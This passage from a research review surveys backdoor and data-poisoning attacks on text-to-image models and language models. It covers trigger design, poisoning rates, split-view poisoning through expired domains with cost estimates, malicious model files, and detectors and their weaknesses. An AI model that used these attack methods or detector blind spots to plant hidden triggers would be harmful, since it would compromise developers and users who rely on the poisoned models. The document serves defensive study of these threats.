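Nightshade and SilentBadDiffusion both use clean-label poison, since their captions match what a person sees in the images. The abstract of *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper, calls its method the first clean-label backdoor attack on text-to-image models. SilentBadDiffusion is arguably an earlier one, because it also has a trigger and Wang and colleagues required every poisoned caption to match its image. The 2026 attack adds a trigger that does not describe the target at all.

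Its images carry faint noise, much like Nightshade's, and its trigger combines a synonym with a particular sentence structure. PaperNotes, a website that summarises research papers, gives the example of turning "A happy woman is talking on cell phone" into "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". Either change alone is common in ordinary writing, but the two rarely occur together.

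The remaining details also come from this summary, so they are less certain than the paper's own figures. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,300 clean pairs and 50 poisoned ones. Human judges found that triggered prompts produced the backdoor target, such as a handgun in place of tableware, 97.2% of the time on average. Three people who checked the poisoned pairs noticed nothing wrong with any of them.

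The attack also needs cover samples, which are clean images whose captions contain only the synonym or only the sentence structure. They teach the model not to activate the backdoor in response to just one of the two. With cover samples, half of the trigger activated the backdoor less than 5% of the time, down from more than 80%. The attacker supplied 300 cover samples and 50 altered images, which together made up almost 10% of the 3,650 training examples. The poisoning rate is 1.4% if we count only the altered images.

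A developer could remove a trigger that depends on wording by writing new captions for every image. However, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) cites research in which the attacker poisons the captioning model instead, and so reaches the image generator indirectly.

### Does clean data dilute the poison?

Wang and colleagues tested dilution directly. They kept an average of 118 poisoned images and increased the number of clean ones. In a second test, they kept 10,000 clean images and used only some of the poison. The table combines the two and sorts the results by poisoning rate:

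| Poisoned images | Clean images | Poisoning rate | Images that infringed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

In these experiments, the poisoning rate predicts the attack's success much better than the number of poisoned images does. Thirty-six poisoned images among 10,000 worked almost as well as 118 among 30,000, and 59 in the smaller dataset worked better than 118 in the larger one. The model went through its training data 100 times in every case, so it trained on each poisoned image equally often in both datasets. The extra training on clean images alone therefore weakened the attack.

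Wang and colleagues stress that the attack still worked at a rate of 0.20%. A copyright owner who can generate thousands of images and needs only a few infringing ones as evidence may find 1.13% enough, but it is too low for someone who wants a reliable trigger. A real training set would also be thousands of times larger than 60,000 images.

In language models, by contrast, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were too few. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained the models from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The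 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

The increase in model size does not fully explain this. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, plus poisoned examples that planted a backdoor to make it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw the infringement rate fall by more than 90% when they increased the clean data only twelvefold.

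Of the several differences between the experiments that could explain the contrast, the most important may be how often the trigger appears in the clean data. Ordinary text hardly ever contains a well-chosen trigger phrase, so adding more of it does not make the model unlearn the backdoor. In Nightshade, every clean picture of a dog counteracts the poison. SilentBadDiffusion falls in between, because its trigger consists of ordinary descriptions that also fit many clean pictures. In the formula for Nightshade, a rare trigger makes $f$ almost zero, so the size of the dataset stops mattering. The experiments on federated learning are consistent with this explanation, since backdoors on rare inputs needed smaller changes there.

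The tasks also differ in difficulty. The language backdoor only has to produce gibberish, and the poisoned documents contain examples of it. The poisoned images in SilentBadDiffusion never include the finished picture, and the attack succeeds only if the model produces several elements together in roughly the right form. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

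No one seems to have run the equivalent experiment on image generators, keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the size of the model and dataset. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents the importance of the number of poisoned samples as a finding about generative AI in general, but the evidence it gives is the result with 250 documents.

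The closest work at a realistic scale concerns image-text encoders. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports an attack on an encoder trained on LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. With 1,000 images poisoned, or 0.00025%, the encoder gave the attacker's chosen label to a particular image 60% of the time. This shows that a very low poisoning rate can work on image data. But the attack affected one known image and used no general trigger. It was also tested at only one dataset size, so it cannot show whether the number of poisoned images needed would stay constant as the dataset grows. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), another attack on encoders, success stopped rising at 35 poisoned samples per target image. Its test of larger datasets kept the poisoning rate fixed, so the number of poisoned samples grew with the dataset.

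Trigger-free attacks on generators have used much higher poisoning rates. The *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) adds a company's logo to training images so that a model inserts it into pictures for all kinds of prompts. The researchers tested it on SDXL at rates of 25%, 50% and 100%. A much lower rate was enough when they tied the logo to a phrase such as "high quality, 4K" or to one kind of object, such as backpacks. A second model, trained on pictures from the poisoned one, also produced the logo, so the attack can reach developers who never collected the original images.

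### Are stronger models easier to backdoor?

The title of the SilentBadDiffusion paper makes a general claim about stronger models. The argument is plausible: the attack needs a model that can follow a detailed prompt and combine several elements, and better models do this better. The evidence comes from five versions of Stable Diffusion at a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Version | Infringement rate, Pokémon | Infringement rate, Midjourney pictures |
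|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 18.14% |
| 1.2 | 13.43% | 32.52% |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 44.62% |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 47.61% |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 45.47% |

The attack clearly worked better on the last three versions than on the first two. The differences among those three are small for a test with 20 pictures, and version 1.5 did slightly worse than 1.4. Wang and colleagues explain this by citing an outside evaluation that rated 1.5 a little below 1.4. That fits their argument, but a gap of about two points is weak evidence for it. All five versions also come from one line of models, each made by further training an earlier one. The comparison shows that extra training made this model easier to attack in this way, but it doesn't show that larger or newer designs are more vulnerable.

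The *Nightshade* results show no clear trend with model size. SDXL has about three times as many weights as Stable Diffusion 2. With 200 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on SDXL and 87% on Stable Diffusion 2. When the attack targeted an art style with 100 images and the prompts named only artists of that style, it succeeded 77% of the time on SDXL and 81% on Stable Diffusion 2. The small model trained from scratch was easier to poison with mislabelled images than any of the larger ones, probably because it had seen far fewer clean examples.

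For language models the evidence is somewhat stronger. Souly and colleagues found that larger models learned the backdoor from a smaller share of poisoned text. This agrees with earlier work they cite by Bowen and colleagues, in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. But the main experiment by Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together, so it does not isolate the effect of size. To settle the question for image generators, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same pictures with the same poison.

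## Observations of public datasets and model repositories

The text-to-image experiments do not show how often attackers get the access they need, or whether the risk grew as image generators became popular. Researchers have studied these questions by examining the files that people download. Most of their studies measure exposure, meaning that an attacker could have tampered with a file, and far fewer report incidents of actual tampering.

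### The Caffe Model Zoo in 2017

The BadNets paper includes an early audit of a public model repository. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of trained networks. It had 39 models, mostly for recognising images.

A wiki page listed the models. Each entry linked to a short description that gave the web address of the weights and sometimes a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered.

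The simplest way to attack this system was to edit the wiki, either adding a backdoored model or redirecting an existing link, and to supply a valid checksum for the malicious file. An attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file during an unencrypted download. Caffe's download script would catch either of these because the checksum would no longer match, but people who downloaded the file by hand might not check.

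Twenty-two of the linked entries had no checksum. One model, Network in Network, had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect that the owner updated the weights and forgot to update the checksum. The audit therefore found that models were exposed to tampering, but it found no attack. It also gives a reason not to treat a file's popularity as evidence that it is safe.

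### Repositories today

Public repositories have grown much larger since then. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest one, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, though it gives no separate figure for image models. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of them publish compressed or adapted versions of models that companies released, so more users now get their weights from someone other than the original developer.

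Civitai specialises in image generation. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 files published there between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94.04% were adapters and 4.28% were complete models. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, as reporting that Civitai trained 868,069 adapters a month. The published files average fewer than 10,000 a month, so most adapters trained there probably never become public.

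The most popular adapters have hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, according to *Customization under Fire*, and users choose adapters by preview images, titles and ratings because they have no practical way to inspect them. The typical adapter reaches far fewer people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total, or roughly 440 each on average.

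Downloads on Hugging Face are even more concentrated. The top 200 models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, and about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads. An attacker who uploads a new file will therefore usually reach few people. To reach many, the attacker has to replace a popular file, imitate one, or make a new file popular.

### How much do systems reuse the same files?

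A backdoor in one file can affect every system that depends on it. For adapters, the best evidence comes from a commercial image service. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the service's requests used at least one adapter. Of the 874 adapters, 786 worked with only one or two base models, and five worked with 18 or more. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) cites figures for what appears to be the same service, where the top 5% of adapters made up 53.5% of all uses over 24 days, so a few dozen files account for most of the exposure there.

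Text encoders are more widely shared. Mixpeek's *clip-vit-large-patch14*, a vendor's page about one version of CLIP, lists 28.6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, but many of these downloads have nothing to do with image generation, since people also use CLIP to search and sort pictures.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a file. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including those from automated systems that fetch the same model repeatedly. The counts can fall, too. Hugging Face's model list *Text-to-Image History* showed 5.33 million downloads for SDXL in May 2024. By June 2026, *stable-diffusion*, a list by the user cirimus, showed 1.01 million for the same model.

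Users have moved to newer models. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base for adapters on Civitai. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected 63,288 image adapters from a large, unnamed platform. Of those with a known base model, 68.7% were for FLUX, 18.5% for SDXL and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most published backdoors were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, so those tests provide little direct evidence about the adapters that dominate this newer collection.

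### Malicious code is not a backdoor in the weights

Reports of "malicious models" on public repositories usually concern ordinary malware. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. An attacker can hide code in such a file without changing what the model does. A backdoor, by contrast, is in the model's weights and needs no separate program.

| | Malicious code in the file | Backdoor in the weights |
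|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | when someone loads or runs the model | when the input contains the trigger |
| What the attacker gains | possible control of the user's computer | control of the model's output |
| Effect of a format that stores only numbers | blocks it | none |

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that the Safetensors format protects against code hidden in a model file but not against malicious model behaviour. *PickleBall* (2025) found pickle files, which lack this protection, in about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories it studied, and models available only in that format had more than 400 million downloads a month.

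In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) searched for malicious code by running models and watching what they did to the computer. Their system loads each model in an isolated process, gives it a made-up input if it needs one, and records every request to the operating system. It compares these requests with 195 patterns of known attacks, such as reading a password file and sending its contents to an outside address.

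A scan of 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between March 25 and May 5, 2026 found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. The study describes two of these as real-world malware. One gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before it was found. The other was disguised as a set of adapter weights, and it collected information about the user's computer and sent it to outside servers.

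Four existing scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. This comparison favours the new system, because the list contains only models that it had found. Ali and Case also ran the existing scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected the 565 that the scanners flagged. Only eight were malicious, but the new system had missed three of them, so the true total among the 145,000 is probably higher than 41.

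An earlier scan, cited in the new study, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 7,700. The new study's own scan found about 1 in 2,600 on Hugging Face. The two scans used different methods, so the higher rate is not good evidence that attacks became more common.

None of this measures backdoors in weights. A backdoored generator that draws a zebra when the prompt contains "beautiful dog" makes the same requests to the operating system as a clean one, so this kind of scan would not flag it.

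### Have attackers backdoored public image models?

As of November 2026, none of these audits and scans has reported a confirmed backdoor planted by an attacker in a public text-to-image model. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because no study tested large numbers of public models for hidden triggers.

Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, came closest. They wanted to identify adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material without generating any images, and were concerned that uploaders could hide this purpose behind a trigger. They therefore examined the training records that some software stores inside adapter files. Of the 63,288 adapters, 13,224 had detailed records. They looked for features that would fit a hidden behaviour:

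| Feature in the training record | Share of adapters |
|---|---|
| Training of the text encoder | 49.5% |
| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
| Rare trigger word on a minority of the images | 1.9% |
| Extra training to preserve normal behaviour | 1.6% |
| Rare trigger word and extra training together | 0.2% (22 adapters) |

The 22 adapters in the last row are not confirmed backdoors, because adapters made for ordinary personalisation can also have both features. The count can also miss backdoors, since an attacker can delete or falsify the record, and an attack like MasqLoRA, which uses everyday words as its trigger, would not fit the pattern. The count could therefore be higher or lower than the true number of backdoors.

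Trigger words reveal little about whether an adapter contains a backdoor. Uploaders to Civitai often publish them so that people know how to use an adapter, and *What Lurks Within?* found that they do not always describe the content well. A word that changes the picture is suspicious only if it does something that the uploader concealed. To establish that, an auditor would have to guess the trigger, compare the results with those of the clean base model and rule out an honest mistake in training.

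### Buying part of a dataset

An attacker who only supplies data must get it into a dataset that somebody uses, and most of the experiments assume this has happened. Carlini and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker could do it. Large image-text datasets usually contain captions and web addresses but not the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user who trains on such a dataset therefore has to download the pictures from the original sites.

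This leads to an attack that they call split-view poisoning:

1. The maintainers collect an address and a caption while the site shows a harmless picture.
2. The site's owner stops paying for the domain name, and it expires.
3. The attacker buys the name and puts a different picture at the old address.
4. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's picture with the original caption.

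The attacker does not need to know when the next download will happen, and nobody involved in making the dataset has to do anything wrong.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain from two locations, in May and again in August 2022, and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. According to the text of the paper, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset. A revised table with 2023 prices gives slightly lower minimums, between 0.01% and 0.61%.

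The next table uses those revised figures for six of the datasets. The number of pictures is the share multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Size | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.1 million | 0.61% | about 600 | at least 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 0.08% | about 2,600 | at least 29 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 0.12% | about 14,000 | not given |
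| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.05% | about 204,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 0.10% | about 747,000 | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 million | 0.01% | about 232,000 | at least 7 |

The largest datasets look safest by poisoning rate but not by poison count. The same $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting a share of LAION-2B-en about 60 times smaller than that of FaceScrub, but almost 400 times as many pictures. The datasets also differ in age, and older ones have had more time for their domains to expire. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total, because collecting the dataset had taken almost a year.

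### How often do people download these datasets?

A changed picture affects only people who download the dataset after the change. To find out how many people do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they did not poison anything.

The researchers' domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. Requests from one IP address counted as a download of a dataset if they covered at least 90% of its pictures on those domains and at least half of all requests from that address were for those pictures. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The method misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses.

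A count of full downloads also misses people who use only part of a dataset. The billion-picture collections had fewer full downloads than some smaller ones, partly because people use them to make subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose pictures come almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. A poisoned picture could reach a subset without anyone downloading the whole collection, but only if it passed the subset's filter.

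These figures measure demand in 2022 and 2023. They do not show how many downloads led to a trained image generator or how often developers still download the same lists.

### What a domain buyer cannot change

Data-only attacks on text-to-image models generally assume that the attacker writes the captions. The buyer of a domain controls the picture, but the caption stays as it was in the published list. Some attacks would still be possible under this restriction, while others would not:

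| Attack | What the captions need | Could a domain buyer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pictures | an ordinary word, such as "dog" | yes, by replacing the picture |
| Nightshade | an ordinary word, with a disguised picture | yes, with suitable existing captions |
| SilentBadDiffusion | descriptions of chosen elements | only if such captions already exist |
| Synonym and sentence structure as the trigger | rewritten sentences | only if such captions already exist |
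| Invented word or odd character as the trigger | a string that almost no caption contains | almost never |

Corrupting an ordinary word therefore suits a domain buyer much better than planting a backdoor. By contrast, an attacker who creates a new website controls both the pictures and the captions but cannot be sure that anyone will add the site to a dataset.

Even for an ordinary word, the buyer may not have enough pictures. In the Nightshade experiments, Shan and colleagues needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean pairs related to the target word. Suppose a dataset has $N$ pairs, a share $f$ of them relates to the word, and the attacker buys a share $b$ of all pictures. If the purchased pictures have typical captions, the attack needs

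$$b f N \geq 0.02\,f N \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \geq 2\%$$

The rarity of the word and the size of the dataset cancel out. Spending $1,000 on expired domains would buy control of 0.05% of LAION-400M, which is 40 times too small a share. A larger budget alone would not solve this, because expired domains held only 0.71% of that dataset and 1.51% of COYO-700M.

This estimate is rough and probably too reassuring. An attacker would look for domains with many captions about the target rather than buy typical pictures. The 2% figure also comes from training a small model from scratch, and an update to an existing model may need less poison. Still, by this estimate, 40,000 pictures for $60 is less alarming than it sounds if the attacker wants to change what a generator draws for a common word.

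Carlini and colleagues tested attacks that leave captions unchanged, using an image-text encoder instead of a generator. They searched LAION-400M for suitable captions whose pictures an attacker could buy for $1,000, and replaced 1,000 of those pictures in their own copy. Besides making the encoder mislabel a chosen picture, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, which worked more than 90% of the time. Some attacks on encoders therefore work even if the attacker can't change the captions. Nobody seems to have run the same test on an image generator.

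### The search for real attacks on datasets

Because split-view poisoning had been possible for years, Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already done it. They looked for domains that had changed owners and begun serving different images since the dataset's release.

The researchers had the original pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain fitted the pattern. Its new owner was holding the name for resale and returned an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison of the files suggested two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had saved the pictures in another format.

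In LAION-400M, 175 million pictures had changed by April 2022 and 183 million by August. So many innocent changes make a small attack hard to spot. None of the domains fitted the pattern, and a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, contained nothing that looked malicious.

The researchers searched for incidents, which is rare in this field, and found none. However, the search covered two datasets up to 2022 and only one method of attack. It would have missed a website owner who poisoned their own pictures, or pictures already poisoned when the maintainers first collected them. For LAION-400M, the researchers had only CLIP's representations of the original pictures, so they could also have missed a change that barely affected those representations.

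### Checksums and signatures

A checksum for every picture prevents split-view poisoning. The maintainers compute $h_i = H(x_i)$ from the original picture $x_i$ and publish it with the web address. Whoever downloads picture $x_i'$ later keeps it only if

$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

Here $H$ is a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find a second file with the same result.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 checksums: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B and the two Conceptual Captions collections. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, an option to verify the checksums. Three similar datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no checksums.

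An exact-match check rejects many usable pictures because websites change their files for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A developer using the check would lose the other 1.8 million. Looser checks that tolerate resizing would keep many of them, but an attacker can design a picture to pass such a check. Developers therefore have a reason to leave the exact-match check off, and there is no count of how many use it.

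Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that repositories require digital signatures for model files. An attacker who can edit a model's page can replace the checksum along with the file, but cannot produce a valid signature without the publisher's secret key. Hugging Face has since introduced model signing and automatic scanning. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that few publishers have adopted them and that platforms have no common standard for verifying models.

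A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. This would stop an attacker from passing off altered weights as the original, one of the attacks that Struppek and colleagues imagined. A signature does not help if the publisher added the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

### Did popularity raise the risk?

It is useful to split the risk into three factors:

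$$\text{users affected} \approx \text{attempts} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{users per success}$$

Popularity can affect each factor differently. If the number of attack attempts and the number of users affected per successful attack both double while the success rate halves, the total number of affected users still doubles.

The evidence is strongest that each successful attack can now reach more users. A backdoor in a leading model or a shared text encoder could reach far more people than one in any of the Caffe Model Zoo's 39 models. But such wide reach is mainly limited to files from well-known publishers, which are harder for an outsider to replace. Most new uploads reach few people, and most adapters in the production service worked with only one or two base models.

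More reuse also gives a compromised file more ways to spread. Developers fine-tune popular models, compress them and train new models on their output. The logo in the Silent Branding Attack spread through training on model output. Scraping adds another route, since each of the 800 dataset downloads gave the owner of an expired domain a new opportunity to supply a compromised file. Nobody has traced a malicious behaviour through a chain of reuse outside a laboratory.

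It is harder to measure whether popularity led to more attempts. The scan by Ali and Case allows a rough comparison between platforms. If the 40,000 models from ModelScope and Kaggle had contained malicious code as often as those from Hugging Face, the most popular of the three, about 16 of them would have been malicious. The scan found none, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, some of the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face may have been tests by security researchers, who also prefer the most popular platform. If we count only the two that Ali and Case describe as real-world malware, we would expect fewer than one on the other two platforms, so finding none there is weak evidence of a difference. The platforms may also screen uploads differently.

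Attackers have plausible motives for planting backdoors, but these are mostly undocumented. A backdoor in an image generator gives an attacker control over some pictures, which could be valuable for advertising, propaganda or getting around a filter. Malware offers a more direct profit because it can give an attacker passwords or control of a computer. Nightshade is the clearest case of popularity creating a motive, because artists wanted to poison training data only after companies began training widely used generators on their work.

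For several reasons, popularity could also lower the success rate. One is dilution, which weakened SilentBadDiffusion but not the rare trigger in the language models that Souly and colleagues trained. Dilution also protects less if larger datasets contain more pictures that an attacker can buy, as the prices of expired domains suggest.

Developers of popular models may have the resources to curate their data better. They can remove pictures that do not match their captions, write new captions and verify checksums. A company that does all this would stop most of the attacks open to a domain buyer. Volunteers and small companies also train image models, but they are less likely to have the staff for this work.

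User scrutiny is a less convincing protection. None of the 24 comments mentioned the wrong checksum in the Caffe Model Zoo, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the remote-control malware in the three days after its upload. Both problems were easier to find than a backdoor, because they showed up in a file check or in the program's behaviour. A very popular model may get more expert attention, but no study has measured whether this exposes hidden triggers.

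People who use a closed image generator through a company's website never download the weights, so an attacker cannot give them an altered copy. Growth in these services therefore does not increase the risk from malicious uploads as growth in downloads does. But the company may still train on web data, and outsiders cannot check that data for poisoned examples if the company keeps it private.

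## Tests of detection and removal

A scan for malicious code cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights, so anyone who downloads an image generator needs other tests. Detectors look for signs of a trigger while the model processes a prompt. Removal methods change the weights so that the trigger stops working.

### Why classifier defences do not carry over

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger one label at a time, but an image generator has no list of labels. The backdoor target could be any picture, object or style, so a defender would not know which target to test.

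The trigger is just as hard to find. A program can adjust the pixels of a patch a little at a time and measure the effect, but it can't change one word gradually into another. CLIP's text encoder has 49,408 tokens. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed about 14 seconds to generate a picture on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, trying every token once would take eight days, and trying every pair more than a thousand years.

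Other defences for classifiers check the input by altering it in several ways and flagging it if the label never changes, because a trigger usually overrides everything else. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues call this assumption "trigger dominance" and show that it fails for some image generators. If a backdoor only adds a patch or turns a dog into a cat, the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. The check also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate several pictures for each prompt.

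Fine-pruning does not need labels, but a defender would have to apply it to both the text encoder and the denoiser without knowing which contains the backdoor.

### Attention maps

The cross-attention weights for each token form a map over the picture. In a clean model, the map for "dog" is normally strongest where the dog will appear. Wang and colleagues noticed that a trigger makes the maps of the other tokens resemble its own. They suggest that the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce the picture tied to it.

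The simpler of their two detectors measures how much the maps differ:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar{M}\big\|_F$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$, averaged over all denoising steps, $\bar{M}$ is the mean of the $L$ maps, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squared differences. A prompt that scores below 2.5 counts as triggered. The other detector learns from examples how the maps vary together in clean and triggered prompts.

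Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks. They set up the detectors on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, then tested them on another 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 prompts with new triggers. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the previous two columns and assumes equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts for each attack.

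| Detector | Attack | Triggered prompts caught | Alarms that were correct | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Rickrolling | 97.8% | 92.5% | about 8% |
| Threshold | VillanDiffusion | 95.8% | 66.1% | about 49% |
| Learned | Rickrolling | 85.8% | 96.6% | about 3% |
| Learned | VillanDiffusion | 95.0% | 80.2% | about 23% |

The paper's headline result is an F1 score of 88.9%, which combines the first two measures. This score barely reflects the false alarms on the VillanDiffusion models, where the detectors' threshold flagged roughly half of all clean prompts.

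Both detectors add only about 10 milliseconds to the time needed to generate a picture. But they use maps from all 50 denoising steps, so they can't flag an attack until the picture is almost finished.

A real defender would not know which attack to prepare for. When Wang and colleagues trained the learned detector only on VillanDiffusion, it caught 67.6% of the Rickrolling prompts, compared with 85.8% when they trained it on both attacks.

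### Neuron activity in the first denoising step

Zhai and colleagues masked one word at a time in prompts to backdoored models and measured the change in neuron activity. In models with Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion backdoors, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt changed very little, as expected under trigger dominance. With BadT2I and EvilEdit, masking an ordinary word still had an effect. In all four, masking the trigger had a larger effect than masking an ordinary word, especially in the early steps.

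Their detector, NaviT2I, uses this difference:

1. Replace each meaningful word in turn with a blank token.
2. Run only the first denoising step for each version of the prompt.
3. Measure how much the outputs of the network's layers change.
4. Flag the prompt if one word causes a much larger change than the others.

In slightly simplified form, the change between the original prompt $c$ and a version $c'$ with one word masked is

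$$\delta(c,c')=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\big\|A_\ell(c)-A_\ell(c')\big\|_1$$

where $A_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and $n_\ell$ is the number of values in it.

Zhai and colleagues also switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation. In their examples, the final picture matched the earlier prompt, even when the later one was used for more of the steps. They proved that, for an idealised, perfectly trained model, the prompt's influence on the noise prediction shrinks exponentially as the noise decreases. Intuitively, the prompt can change little in an almost finished picture.

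NaviT2I takes 7% to 14% of the time needed to generate a picture, and it can stop a prompt before the model generates an image. Zhai and colleagues report accuracy about 20% higher on average than that of the best earlier method. They say that earlier detectors make generation take two to five times as long, which is hard to reconcile with T2IShield's 10 milliseconds. Their figure may include T2IShield's much slower search for the trigger.

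NaviT2I masks one word at a time, so it suits triggers that depend on one or two words. If the trigger is a whole sentence, there may be no single word that stands out.

### Scaled attention

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, found that earlier detectors became much less reliable against IBA, an attack that uses natural sentences as triggers. Their own detector, SET, disturbs the model slightly and measures its reaction. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the layer combines the information from the prompt:

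$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

If two words have scores of 2 and 1 for one region of the picture, their weights are normally 73% and 27%, but with $\lambda=2$ they become 88% and 12%. This kind of disturbance usually causes a small, smooth change in the layer's output on clean prompts, while the change tends to be larger and less regular on triggered prompts.

SET measures these changes for several values of $\lambda$ and in several layers. It learns the normal range from a small set of clean prompts and flags anything outside it, so it does not need examples of an attack.

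Across their tests, Li and colleagues report that SET's accuracy was 6.5% higher than that of the best earlier detector, and its AUROC 9.1% higher. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing gives 50%. The gains were largest for triggers in natural sentences. SET needs access to the model's internal layers, and the computation it requires should rise with the number of scaling factors.

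### Consistency across denoising steps

*STEDiff* describes an attack, STEBA, and a detector, STEDF. The detector looks for unusual patterns in the weights and uneven behaviour over the denoising steps.

NDDL, from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, learns what normal denoising looks like. At each step $t$, it summarises the attention maps, the unfinished latent and the predicted noise in a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next list, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$. The error is

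$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\big\|r_{t+1}-\hat{r}_{t+1}\big\|_2^2$$

NDDL averages this error over short groups of steps and uses the largest average as the prompt's score. This prevents an average over the whole process from hiding a brief disturbance.

The defender sets the threshold at $\mu+m\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on clean prompts. If those scores were normally distributed, $m=2$ would flag about 2.3% of clean prompts and $m=3$ about 0.13%. The study does not report the actual false-alarm rate or the running time.

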